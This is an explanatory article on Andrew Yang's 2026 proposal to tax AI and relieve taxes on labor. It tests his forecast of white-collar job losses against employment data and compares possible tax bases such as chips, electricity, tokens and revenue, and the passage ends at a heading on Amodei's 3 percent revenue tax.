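# Andrew Yang's 2026 proposal to tax AI computing and protect jobs

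## What Andrew Yang proposed in 2026

Andrew Yang is an American entrepreneur who ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. His main promise was a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, regardless of work or income. He dropped out in February 2020 and later endorsed Joe Biden. He then founded the Forward Party, which he co-chairs, and he runs Noble Mobile, a wireless company that pays customers for spending less time on their phones. The company's business thinking is that AI will hold wages down, which Yang believes creates an opening for startups that cut what consumers spend (Herrera, 2026, *Andrew Yang says the next startup wave isn't building AI*).

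In 2026 Yang called on the United States to tax AI and stop taxing human labor. He made the case on television, podcasts and in his newsletter. He has not published a bill or a full design, so the details of the tax are scattered across short remarks he made months apart to different audiences.

### The terms

Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialized chips in data centers, that trains and runs AI models. A token is the unit of text or other data that a model reads and writes, and AI companies meter and bill much of their service by the token. A compute tax is a levy on computing power, measured by chips, chip-hours, energy or something similar. A token tax is a levy on the use of AI, charged as a fixed amount per token or a percentage of revenue from selling tokens. Journalists do not always distinguish between the two. For example, Moneywise's *‘AI is going to gut white-collar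 employment’* treats a charge on the tokens a business uses as one version of a compute tax, alongside a tax on data center operators. "AI tax" is a loose term for any levy aimed at AI.

A tax base is the thing or amount that a government taxes. Wages are the base of the US payroll tax, which employers and workers each pay in part. Tax incidence describes who ends up poorer because of a tax, which may not be whoever sends the payment to the government. If an AI company owed a tax on every token and raised its prices to match, its customers would bear the tax. The payroll tax is the standard example. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that economists generally assume workers bear most of even the employer's share, through lower take-home pay. That assumption complicates Yang's description of the payroll tax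 as a cost that discourages employers from hiring.

### His statements in order

Yang first wrote about an AI tax as someone else's proposal. On June 9, 2025, in his newsletter *The Future Economy* (2025), he passed on a warning from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI would wipe out entry-level office work. He cited the fact that Amodei "is proposing an AI tax" as evidence that Amodei was not simply talking up his own business. Yang did not take up the tax himself. That week he was promoting timebanking, a system in which people earn credits by doing things for one another, such as tutoring a neighbor's child, and spend them on rides or cooked meals. But he already had the aim that he later attached to the tax. He wrote that jobs give people community, structure and purpose, and that the goal should be to keep as many such arrangements as possible.

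By March 2026, Yang was advocating the tax himself. On CNBC's *Squawk Box*, he argued that governments tax things to discourage them, and that with jobs under threat they should stop discouraging employment. "We should actually try to stop taxing labor," he said, adding that they should start taxing AI (Angelo, *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*, Fortune, March 13, 2026).

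He retold the exchange a week after the broadcast in his newsletter post *Tax the Bots*. The anchor Becky Quick had asked him what to do about layoffs. By his account, he answered that "we generally tax things we want less of" and recommended Amodei's advice, a token tax of 3 percent of revenue. The money could pay for UBI "among other measures". He also claimed that the change would help preserve millions of jobs and please both workers and employers.

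Much of the post concerned politics. Yang blamed Congress's inaction on a lack of vision and on the $185 million that the AI lobby had gathered, and he predicted a popular backlash that would make some tax on AI necessary. He also responded to the objection that a tax would hand China the lead. He argued that the contest would depend on whether models can improve themselves and whether any company has a lasting advantage, not on the last dollar of spending, and that the American and Chinese industries are already separating into two spheres. This is an argument that a modest tax would do little harm, and it does not cover a large one.

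Two podcasts carried interviews with Yang on April 24. Hard Fork's *Tim Cook’s Legacy + The Future of U.B.I. With Andrew Yang* (2026) has the fuller account of the tax. This summary relies on an automated transcript, so the exact wording is less reliable than the sense. Yang told the hosts, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, that there should be an AI tax and that legislators should have jumped at Amodei's offer. He acknowledged that some people might find 3 percent too low, and he wanted the tax to cover OpenAI and the maker of the Grok models as well as Anthropic. He said income tax discourages both employers and workers, so the country should look for ways to stop relying on it. He summed up his position in a slogan: tax AI, tax the bots, don't tax humans. He suggested using the proceeds to give every American about $1,200 a month, with a clear message that the money came from the gains of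 AI.

The other interview, Prof G Markets' *The AI Job Crisis Andrew Yang Saw Coming* (2026), was more of a debate about whether the job losses are real, which co-host Scott Galloway doubted. Yang conceded that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but based his case on what chief executives tell him privately about their plans. According to the episode's published summary, he advocated both UBI and a negative income tax. Unlike UBI, which pays everyone the same amount, a negative income tax pays only people whose income is below a threshold, and pays them less as they earn more.

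The statement that drew most attention to the tax came in early May, in an explanatory article by Katie Bindley of the Wall Street Journal. MIT's *What Is a ‘Compute Tax’ and Why Is the Idea Gaining Traction?* (2026), a notice named after the article, lists it under May 6 and records that the economist Simon Johnson also spoke to the paper. Yang's quoted remarks are few. According to Moneywise, he told the Journal, "We're at a point now where we need to try and preserve jobs," and predicted that AI would "gut white-collar employment". He said the taxes the biggest AI companies pay are "nowhere near commensurate" to the value AI will end up "both generating and soaking up".

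That comparison is between taxes paid today and value that AI has yet to produce. A company that owes little tax now because it has little profit could owe much more later under the same rules. Yang's case for a new tax depends on the current tax code failing to tax those later profits, and the comparison does not show that it will.

Discussing her article, Bindley described Yang as a proponent of the compute tax who wants to put the proceeds toward a UBI, according to MediaPost's *Will Advertisers Pay A Tax For Using AI?* (2026). Business Report's *Economists are starting to ask whether AI should be taxed* summarizes her article and lists trucking alongside white-collar work and customer service, but as a general worry that it does not attribute to Yang. Yang indicated more clearly on Hard Fork that he expects office jobs to go first and trucking jobs later, when he spoke of uniting the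 junior coder who has just lost a job with the trucker who is going to lose one.

On June 4, Yang returned to *Squawk Box* with a more detailed case. *AI CEO On CNBC* (Richmond, 2026), an account for the financial site 24/7 Wall St., reports his argument that companies expect to spend roughly $1 trillion on AI infrastructure and must save corporate customers hundreds of billions of dollars to earn it back. Yang said those savings can only come from cutting headcount. "The easiest people to fire are the people you haven't hired yet," he said, repeating a line he had attributed on Prof G Markets to chief executives. He added that "we" are replacing junior analysts and engineers with AI, which Richmond took as an admission about Noble Mobile.

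Yang also compared AI with human workers. He said that an employer who hires a young person pays 7 to 10 percent in federal payroll tax, state unemployment tax and the like, plus 8 to 11 percent for health care, so that almost half of the money spent on the worker never reaches the worker. He argued that AI carries no comparable burden. The two costs he quantified add up to only 15 to 21 percent, so his figure of almost half would have to include other deductions, presumably the worker's own taxes. Health insurance is also not a tax, so cutting payroll tax would not reduce that part of the gap between workers and AI.

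Yang restated the argument in late June in a newsletter that circulated under the title *Proposal to tax AI and robots instead of human labor gains attention*. "Is AI going to displace human workers? Of course it is," he wrote, and he called it senseless to suppose that a trillion dollars of data centers would not affect the labor market. The spending shows that investors expect large returns, but not how much of those returns will come from lower payrolls and how much from new products.

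From then on, the payment got more attention than the tax. In July, Yang discussed AI, UBI and a new book of essays on a Crooked Media podcast, under a title that recalled his old campaign, *Andrew Yang Still Wants To Give You $1,000* (2026). On August 18, Scripps News published *Andrew Yang proposes $15K for families as AI transforms US economy* (2026). The April figure of $1,200 a month comes to $14,400 a year for a single person. If the $15,000 is a yearly sum for a whole family, it would give any household of two or more much less than the April figure would.

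In a long interview that the British podcast Triggernometry aired on November 28, Yang said AI would wipe out millions of white-collar jobs and "decimate" media and the arts. According to International Business Times' *Former Democratic Presidential Candidate Makes Bombshell Claims About Dangers Of AI* (2026), he also urged the United States and China to slow AI development and cooperate on its risks. In March he had argued only that competition with China was no reason to leave AI untaxed.

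### The proposal as four claims

Put together, the remarks make an argument with four parts:

1. AI will displace large numbers of workers, in offices first and in jobs such as trucking later.
2. The biggest AI firms pay too little tax for the value that AI will create and absorb.
3. Taxing AI, and taxing human labor less or not at all, will preserve jobs.
4. The public should receive the money, chiefly as a universal basic income.

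Yang combines these claims, but a person can accept some and reject others. Someone might expect heavy job losses and still see no need for a new tax. Michel doubts both, and argues that existing taxes on corporate profits and investment income would already capture the unusually high returns that an AI boom might bring. Someone else might want AI companies to pay more only because the government needs revenue, without believing that the tax would save any jobs.

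Preserving jobs can also conflict with paying for a basic income. Yang's argument that we tax things we want less of treats the tax as a deterrent, like a tax on tobacco. The more companies respond by keeping their staff and buying less AI, the less money the tax raises for the monthly payment. Any revenue that replaces lost payroll tax is also unavailable for that payment. A moderate tax might do a little for both jobs and basic income, but Yang has not said which he would favor when they conflict.

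Yang wants to protect jobs as well as provide a basic income. On the podcast Hard Fork, he called it a misconception that a check replaces a job, because a job also provides structure, community and a place to go in the morning. On that view, a basic income supports people while they build other things to do, and each job saved means fewer people have to do so.

### What he has left open

Yang has not settled on a tax rate. The only number he gives for the tax is Amodei's 3 percent, which he cites as an offer Congress should have accepted.

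Yang has not chosen a tax base. He uses "AI tax", "token tax" and "tax the bots" for much the same idea, and by June he had added robots to it. "Compute tax" seems to be mostly other people's name for it. Michel writes that Yang "wants a tax on computing power" and links to Angelo's March article in Fortune, but in that article Yang talks about taxing AI and never mentions computing power. The term "compute tax" became common after the Journal used it in a headline.

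The wording would matter in a statute because each phrase points to a different taxpayer. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), an inventory from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, sorts the options partly by who pays. Data center taxes fall on operators, owners, investors and cloud providers. A token tax falls on AI companies and the businesses that use their products. A robot tax falls on employers. Read literally, "tax the bots" would tax a company like Noble Mobile for replacing its junior analysts, while a token tax would be charged to Anthropic and affect Noble Mobile only through higher prices. Ramzanali also lists a token tax and an AI revenue tax separately, whereas Yang refers to a token tax of 3 percent of revenue.

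Yang has also not said whether hospitals, universities or small firms would be exempt. According to Moneywise, critics of a broad tax on computing point out that it would raise the cost of drug discovery, fraud detection and weather forecasting, as well as the cost of replacing clerks with AI.

Yang has not given a start date either, though he wants the payments to begin quickly. The hosts of Hard Fork asked him about a plan from Alex Bores, a New York state legislator then running for Congress, for an "AI dividend" that would begin only as certain harms appeared. Yang replied that any dividend was a step in the right direction and that he did not mind how anyone went about it. That is a sensible way to build a coalition, but it does not settle whether the tax should start before the job losses, when it might prevent some, or after them.

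Yang's promise to stop taxing labor is just as vague. In March it sounded like an end to income tax, and on June 4 his example was the payroll tax. According to the headline of VladTV's *Andrew Yang* interview a day later, he agreed with Jeff Bezos that the bottom half of Americans should pay no income tax. These proposals differ greatly in cost. Individual income taxes raised $2.6 trillion in 2025, more than half of federal revenue, and by Angelo's figures people earning $100,000 or less paid about 15 percent of that. Exempting the bottom half would therefore cost the Treasury less than $400 billion a year, while ending the income tax for everyone would cost more than six times as much.

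## The forecast: office jobs first, then trucking

Yang proposed the tax because he expects AI to take a large share of the country's office jobs soon and truck drivers' jobs later. If he is badly wrong, the case for taxing AI to protect jobs is much weaker. He has put figures on this prediction several times since February 2026, and they do not match.

### His numbers

In *The End of the Office*, a February 2026 newsletter post, Yang predicted that millions of white-collar workers would lose their jobs within 12 to 18 months. He also told readers to expect the white-collar workforce, which he put at about 70 million, to shrink by 20 to 50 percent "in the next several years". That would be a loss of 14 million to 35 million jobs.

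Fore (2026) reported in *Ex–presidential candidate Andrew Yang warns that millions of white-collar workers will lose* that he repeated the short-term claim that month in an Instagram video, which drew more than 600,000 views. In April, the hosts of Hard Fork asked whether he agreed with Dario Amodei that half of entry-level white-collar jobs might soon disappear. Yang said that when someone at a debate had asked him for a number, he had answered 20 to 30 percent in five years. He then mentioned the 70 million white-collar workers again, so he seems to have meant 14 million to 21 million jobs, compared with 14 million to 35 million in February.

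Yang called his April figure a little lower than Amodei's, but Amodei's half applies only to entry-level jobs, while Yang's 20 to 30 percent seems to apply to all office work. If so, Yang's forecast is larger unless entry-level jobs make up at least 40 percent of office jobs. Others in the industry go further. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, thinks AI could replace most white-collar work within 18 months.

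Yang's base of 70 million is reasonable. *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' jobs report for October, counts 73.8 million people in management, professional and related occupations. Another 16.2 million work in office and administrative support, which most people would also call white-collar. The report also counts 7.1 million unemployed Americans. Even the low end of Yang's long-term forecast is a loss of about twice that many jobs.

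### How he expects it to happen

Yang wrote in February that many office jobs consist of processing information and presenting it to someone who makes a decision, and that AI can now do the processing, the presenting and perhaps the deciding. In his forecast, one company cuts staff for this reason and investors reward it. Its competitors then cut staff too, to protect their own share prices. Yang quoted an investor whose rule was to sell any company that consists of people at desks looking at computers.

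Companies usually take years to reorganize around a new technology, but pressure from the stock market could shorten that, which is why the forecast job losses would come quickly. Investors do not all think alike, however. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at JPMorgan Chase, advised clients to look for companies that use AI to "supercharge their workforce, rather than simply replace it", according to Scripps News' *Andrew Yang predicts AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs*.

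Yang also argues that the cost of AI eliminates jobs whether or not AI can do the work. His example on Prof G Markets was Oracle, which had just laid off 30,000 people, according to co-host Ed Elson. Yang conceded that AI might not have replaced those workers. But Oracle needed money for a $50 billion bet on AI, he said, so it cut payroll and put the savings into data centers. By June he had extended the argument to the whole economy, claiming that only job cuts could repay the spending on data centers. A company that lays people off to pay for construction may rehire when the construction ends, but it has no reason to if software is doing their work.

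The cuts begin with graduate hiring, where they are hardest to see because an employer that stops recruiting makes no announcement and pays no severance. This is what Yang means when he says the easiest people to fire are the ones a company has not hired yet. He told Prof G Markets that placement rates had collapsed at some computer science programs that used to place 94 percent of their graduates, and he described a UCLA graduate who had searched for work for six months and was driving for Uber.

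Finally, Yang expects the layoffs to hurt people who work outside the office. Former commuters would need fewer shirts laundered and would walk their own dogs, and families without a salary would go to the salon less often. In the February post, he also predicted a surge in personal bankruptcies, emptier downtowns, and the closure of dozens or perhaps hundreds of colleges.

### The private conversations

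Most of Yang's evidence for this is what executives tell him. In February he quoted the chief executive of a publicly traded technology company, who said he was firing 15 percent of his workers and would probably fire another 20 percent in two years and another 20 percent two years after that. Together, those cuts would eliminate about 46 percent of the original staff, close to the top of Yang's range. On Prof G Markets, Yang said he had had very similar conversations with perhaps a dozen chief executives. One told him over breakfast that revenue had tripled while he cut 30 percent of his staff, and that he feared "chaos in the streets" if every company did the same.

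Yang argues that these men had no reason to lie to him. That is probably true, and executives know their own plans long before those plans show up in official statistics. But the sample is poor, because an executive who is frightened about AI and jobs is more likely to call Yang than one who plans to expand. Yang does not name the companies, so nobody can check whether they carried out their plans. A cut that a chief executive will "probably" make in four years also depends on how good AI is by then, which the executive does not know.

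Yang may also be speaking from experience. On June 4, CNBC asked him whether companies were cutting entry-level hiring because of AI. Richmond quotes him as replying, "So are we replacing junior analysts and junior engineers with AI? 100%." Richmond takes "we" to mean Noble Mobile and may be right, but the question was about companies in general, and "we" could just as well mean American business.

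### Why the order changed

When Yang ran for president, he instead warned that automation would hit retail and trucking next. He had concluded that it had already destroyed millions of manufacturing jobs in Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin and Ohio, and that those losses had put Donald Trump in the White House. Friends in Silicon Valley had told him that their products would hit retail and call center workers, and eventually truck drivers.

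Kevin Roose of Hard Fork, who had made a similar prediction in a book, suggested in April that they had both got this wrong, since coders and paralegals seemed to be the first to suffer. Yang answered that his 2018 book, *The War on Normal People*, had a chapter saying that AI would automate white-collar jobs too, but agreed that he had not talked about this while campaigning. He wondered whether he would have done so even if he had expected office jobs to go first, because young office workers losing their jobs make a less sympathetic story in politics. He said that, if asked then, he would have called it unclear which jobs would go first.

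An AI executive told Yang over dinner that he, too, had not known the industry would "do language first". Language models turned out to be the technology that worked, so jobs that consist of reading and writing became exposed rather than truck driving.

Yang's campaign warnings about particular jobs have a mixed record so far. Retail employment rose by about 63,000 in the year to October 2026, to 15.5 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Manufacturing has gained 101,000 jobs since a low in December 2025. His warning has held up best for call centers. Employment in business support services, the industry that includes them, fell by 3.3 percent in the year to October, though the figures do not show how much of that was due to AI. Five years at that pace would cut employment by about 15 percent, somewhat less than the 20 percent at the low end of Yang's forecast for office work.

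### The official employment figures

The latest jobs report, for November 2026, shows that employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and revisions took another 78,000 from September and October, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent, but only because the labor force shrank by about 178,000.

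Little of this resembles Yang's forecast. The largest loss Rainey lists was 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality. Manufacturing and construction both grew, and Rainey credits AI spending with helping manufacturers. One month is also weak evidence either way, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics says a monthly change must reach about 122,000 jobs to be statistically significant.

Employment has grown slowly since the forecast. The monthly figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) show that payrolls grew by 773,000 from February to November 2026, with almost no change or small losses in four of those months. The unemployment rate fell from 4.4 to 4.0 percent. Economists disagree about what this means. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics told clients that the economy is near full employment and is running out of people to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called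 the November report "shockingly weak" and described a country stuck with little hiring and little firing. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas came closest to Yang's view. He sees a new normal in which job growth is slow and rising productivity makes up the difference, but he did not predict that jobs would disappear.

A more direct test is to look at the industries that employ many people in the occupations on Yang's lists. The table uses seasonally adjusted figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' October report.

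| Yang's term | Closest industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Computer systems design | 2,379,700 | 2,354,100 | −1.1% |
| Designer | Specialized design services | 147,300 | 151,300 | +2.7% |
| Accountant | Accounting and bookkeeping | 1,126,400 | 1,125,900 | 0.0% |
| Lawyer | Legal services | 1,228,400 | 1,251,200 | +1.9% |
| Finance | Finance and insurance | 6,737,800 | 6,640,800 | −1.4% |
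| Marketing | Advertising and public relations | 481,100 | 478,200 | −0.6% |
| Consulting | Management and technical consulting | 1,860,000 | 1,905,700 | +2.5% |
| Researcher | Scientific research and development | 906,900 | 925,100 | +2.0% |
| Call-center worker | Business support services | 643,400 | 622,100 | −3.3% |

Together these industries lost about 57,000 jobs out of 15.5 million, or 0.4 percent. They only roughly match the office jobs in Yang's forecast, since a programmer at a bank counts under finance and a receptionist at a law firm counts under legal services. The year also includes four months before Yang wrote his post. Still, millions of dismissals would be hard to miss in this table, and employment in law and consulting, which he named, is growing.

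The information industry, which covers software publishing, telecommunications, film and data processing, has the worst numbers. It lost 119,000 jobs over the year, about 4 percent, and its 6.4 percent unemployment rate was the highest of any industry in the October report. AI could be part of the reason, but telecommunications lost 35,000 of those jobs and film and sound recording lost nearly 20,000, and both industries have other problems.

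Employment in personal and laundry services, which include dry cleaners and hairstylists, rose by 26,000 over the year, or 1.6 percent. In the last step of Yang's forecast, these businesses suffer after mass layoffs, so the increase is what one would expect if the layoffs have not happened yet.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Industry totals could hide serious harm to a small group. The best evidence of such harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study of records from the payroll company ADP. It follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study sorts occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could do, according to published ratings of individual tasks. It then tracks employment in each group by age from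 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

The study found no economy-wide displacement. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, though, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the three least exposed. If the exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 in 2022. They had 89, which is 19 percent fewer. That shortfall is the study's headline number, and readers can easily mistake it for a 19 percent fall in employment.

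Several details fit Yang's account. The gap came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people and much less from companies letting them go, which is what he says executives tell him. It appeared in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright. Where they use it as a help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. And it is growing: by the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent a year earlier. (Earlier versions of the study reported 13 and then 16 percent, but those figures came from a different calculation that adjusted for conditions at each firm, so they do not form a series with the 19.)

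Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers, which conflicts with an important part of Yang's forecast. In February he wrote that companies would fire mid-career workers "in droves" and that middle managers were the most vulnerable because they cost more. But employment of people aged 35 to 40 at these firms grew by 11 percent, the most of any age group. The researchers suggest that AI is good at knowledge someone has written down, which is most of what a new graduate offers, and worse at what people learn on the job. If they are right, the graduates on Yang's list are in trouble and the managers are safer than he thinks, at least for now.

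The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. Part of it disappears when they account for how much education each occupation requires. That could mean that something else is hurting graduates, or that AI is hurting them because of the kind of work they do. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. And the gap is larger in the ADP data, which overrepresent big firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys.

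However, the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology companies and computer occupations. Both findings weaken the most common alternative explanation, that tech companies stopped hiring when borrowing became expensive. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary they published with the paper, add that government records show broadly the same pattern by age and industry. They also acknowledge that their estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices once they adjust for each firm's overall hiring. On balance, AI seems likely to have caused some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

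In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale University's Budget Lab compared how fast the mix of occupations had shifted since ChatGPT with how fast it shifted when computers and the internet spread. They found no discernible disruption across the labor market as a whole. This is consistent with the Stanford study, because workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, and hiring fewer of them changes the national mix of jobs only slowly.

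Goldman Sachs estimated in April 2026 that AI was costing the whole economy about 16,000 jobs a month. That is significant when the country added an average of only 48,000 a month in the year before October. But over 18 months it comes to 288,000 jobs, whereas Yang predicted millions. To reach even 14 million in five years, AI would have to eliminate more than 230,000 jobs a month, over fourteen times the Goldman figure. Losses could accelerate that much, because AI systems are improving fast and the effects on employment probably lag behind what the systems can do, but the pace so far gives little support for that forecast.

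### Galloway's objection and the layoffs blamed on AI

Scott Galloway put the skeptical case to Yang on Prof G Markets in April. He said that if he did not know about AI, he would see nothing unusual in the labor market. Unemployment was near 4 percent. Among young people it was about 10 percent, which he called roughly average by historical standards. Hiring had slowed but not collapsed, and health care, construction and education were still adding jobs. He thought technology companies were mostly correcting for having hired too many people during the pandemic, and that AI gave them a flattering excuse. Galloway expected AI to eliminate some jobs but lead to more new ones, as earlier technologies had.

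Yang accepted the point about excuses, saying that blaming AI makes a company look savvy, while admitting to overhiring means admitting a mistake. His first counterargument was that the unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work. He said at least a couple of hundred thousand Americans had done so, and that the participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, kept falling.

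The labor force participation rate fell from 62.5 percent in November 2025 to 61.8 percent a year later, and the labor force shrank by 1 million. But people leave the labor force for many reasons, including retirement and school. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks directly about the reason Yang gives, and in October it counted 448,000 people who wanted a job but had stopped searching because they believed there were none. Adding them to the unemployed raises the unemployment rate from 4.1 to 4.4 percent, so there is no hidden crisis of people giving up on finding work.

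His other argument, that the harm falls on graduates first, has held up better. Elson noted on the podcast that unemployment among recent graduates had risen above the rate for people without degrees, which used to be unheard of. The Stanford study also supports the argument. The official figures are less clear. Unemployment among people over 25 with a bachelor's degree was 2.6 percent in October, but most new graduates are younger than that. There were 778,000 unemployed people looking for their first job, almost the same number as in June.

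Layoff counts are an unreliable measure of job losses caused by AI. Companies blamed AI for about 55,000 of the more than 1.2 million job cuts in 2025, or under 5 percent. In the Scripps News article, Aliaga of JPMorgan concluded that AI was not yet having "a material impact on aggregate employment". The 55,000 could be too high, if Galloway is right that companies use AI as an excuse. It could also be far too low, because it leaves out graduates who were never hired because of AI. Cases like Oracle are ambiguous even when all the facts are known, since a company that fires people to pay for data centers has cut jobs because of AI without replacing anyone with it.

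Galloway was therefore right about the labor market as a whole, but one group was already in trouble, as Yang had said. Galloway said he might be wrong, and Yang said he was entirely comfortable using evidence to settle their remaining disagreement.

### Trucking

Yang now expects AI to displace truck drivers after office workers, but he has not said when. He thinks plumbers, electricians and people who repair heating systems are safe for the foreseeable future because nobody will send a robot to a customer's home.

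Aurora Innovation, an American developer of self-driving technology, began commercial freight runs without a human driver between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. Long highway routes in good weather are the easiest part of trucking to automate, and because a driverless truck can run without rest breaks, it can do the work of more than one driver. Driverless trucking is still small compared with the whole industry. If 1,000 driverless trucks each replaced three drivers, they would displace 3,000 people, while American trucking companies employ 1.47 million.

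Trucking companies had 1,472,600 employees in October 2025 and 1,471,300 a year later, a fall of 0.1 percent. These figures only roughly track the number of drivers, because they include mechanics and dispatchers and leave out self-employed drivers and those who work for retailers or manufacturers. Courier and messenger companies have added 71,000 jobs since February. Transportation and warehousing as a whole lost 13,000 jobs in November, though no evidence links that loss to automation.

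If driverless trucks spread quickly, they will affect workers who already find it harder to get another job than the office workers Yang now worries about most. Unemployment in transportation and material-moving occupations was 5.6 percent in October, compared with 2.1 percent in management and professional occupations.

### What to look for by August 2027

Twelve to 18 months from February 2026 is February to August 2027. The forecast can be checked once the government publishes the August 2027 employment figures on September 3 of that year.

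Yang's wording makes his prediction harder to judge than it should be. Many office workers lose their jobs in any year, and most find others. If "millions of white-collar workers" counts everyone laid off for any reason, the prediction could come true in an ordinary economy. For the prediction to be meaningful, AI has to cause the job losses, and there have to be fewer office jobs or at least more people out of work.

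A fair threshold would be 2 million, the smallest number that counts as millions. If that many people in management and professional occupations lost their jobs and could not find new ones, unemployment in the group would rise from October's 2.1 percent to about 4.8 percent. Employment in the group would drop well below 73.8 million, and professional and business services, which has added 269,000 jobs since October 2025, would be shrinking. (The government adjusts its population estimates every January, so small changes between 2026 and 2027 will not mean much.)

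A recession could produce the same figures even if AI had no effect, but the job losses would extend to builders and factory workers as well as accountants. Yang's forecast implies that losses will fall on occupations where AI can do the tasks itself. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) presents a monthly dashboard of employment by age and exposure to AI, which anyone can check for this pattern. The clearest sign would be an employment gap between more and less exposed workers in their thirties and forties, the group in which Yang predicted mass firings. The Stanford researchers have so far found no such gap.

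If office employment is still growing in August 2027 and only the youngest workers have fallen behind, the February forecast will have been wrong, even though Yang identified a real problem in entry-level hiring. His five-year forecast could still prove right, because it runs until 2031. But AI would then have to eliminate at least 14 million office jobs in less than four years, after having little effect on the total in the first sixteen months.

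## What would be taxed: chips, tokens or revenue

To tax a company for replacing a junior analyst with AI, a government would have to know that this had happened, which is hard to tell from employment figures. An AI tax therefore has to fall on something easier to measure: the chips that run the models, the hours they run or the electricity they use, the tokens they produce, or the money customers pay. Economists have proposed most of these. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) lists academic proposals for taxes on AI chips, energy and tokens, alongside older ideas such as taxing robots or capital income. The tax Yang endorses is on revenue, although its name includes the word "token".

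### Equipment and services

In *The future of tax policy*, a Brookings Institution article, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) sort AI taxes by whether they fall on equipment or on the services it provides. Taxes on AI hardware and robot ownership fall on a stock, which is what a company has at a given moment, such as 100,000 chips on January 1. Taxes on tokens and digital services fall on a flow, which is measured over a period, such as a year's token sales. An owner owes a tax on equipment even if it sits idle, while a tax on services is due only when somebody uses AI.

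The phrase "compute tax" can mean a tax on chips and data centers or a tax on their use. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, follows Korinek and Lockwood in separating the two. A tax on chip-hours or electricity is harder to classify. It taxes a flow, but it works much like a tax on the equipment because it is charged on what goes into a data center rather than what customers get out of it.

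Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxing services and advise against taxing equipment for now, because they think an equipment tax would discourage productive investment. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no part in the article.) But they would tax tokens only when consumers use them, and exempt sales between businesses. The tax would fall on a person chatting with an AI model at home but not on a bank that replaced its analysts with one. Yang wants close to the opposite, so their support for token taxes does not extend to his.

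### Chips and data centers

An equipment tax would charge the owner a yearly fee for each AI chip, or a percentage of the value of its chips and buildings. Ramzanali lists a computer equipment tax as option 11 of 34, next to a tariff or export fee on AI chips, which the government would collect once, at the border. The owner is often a cloud company or a data center investor, so an AI developer that rents its computing would pay only through higher rent.

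This tax would be fairly easy to collect because data centers are hard to hide and a small number of companies own most of the big ones. Owners could avoid it by building in another country, and chipmakers could help them avoid it by designing chips that fall just outside the legal definition. Nvidia did this under American export controls when it made the A800 and H800 for China to stay within the performance limits. If the tax is a percentage of value, owners also have a reason to claim that last year's chips are worth very little.

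Under a chip tax, the owner owes the same amount however the chip is used, whether to draft legal memos, look for tumors in scans or run a weather simulation with no AI in it.

### Chip-hours and electricity

A tax on use would charge data center operators for each hour a chip runs or each kilowatt-hour it consumes. Most of the records exist, because cloud companies already bill customers for chip time and electricity is metered. Ramzanali's list includes a data center electricity tax (option 3) but no tax on chip-hours. The closest option is a cloud computing tax (option 9).

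The version that has attracted politicians is a tax on electricity. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon has introduced H.R. 10102, which would charge data centers larger than 1 megawatt 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts also wants to begin by taxing the energy data centers use.

An operator could avoid an electricity tax by moving abroad, or by generating its own power if the law covers only electricity from the grid. It could also reduce the tax by buying more efficient chips. That would help relieve the power grid but wouldn't protect jobs, which is Yang's aim, since a model that uses less electricity can replace an analyst just as well. And because data centers also stream films and store bank records, the tax would fall on many companies that have little to do with AI.

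### Tokens

A per-token charge taxes the AI provider based on the token counts it already keeps for billing. Mallory McMorrow, then a Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed one in May 2026 at a fraction of a cent per token, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The fraction would have to be extremely small. Providers price tokens by the million, and a tenth of a cent per token is $1,000 per million. If a million tokens sold for $5, a 3 percent tax would be 15 millionths of a cent per token.

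Providers also decide how their models split text into tokens, so the same word can be one token in one model and three in another, and a company facing a per-token tax could make its tokens longer. Some tokens are invisible to the customer because many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Paper Notes' *Token Taxes*, a summary of an academic proposal, warns that providers could profit by leaving these tokens out of the count. As a remedy, it describes a series of audits that start with cheap tests from outside and end, where necessary, with inspectors who have access to the model itself.

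A fixed charge per token would also raise the price of the cheapest AI by the largest percentage. Fifteen cents per million tokens would add 3 percent to a $5 price and 30 percent to a 50-cent price. This would push customers toward more expensive models, which are often the best able to replace workers.

### Revenue, and Amodei's 3 percent

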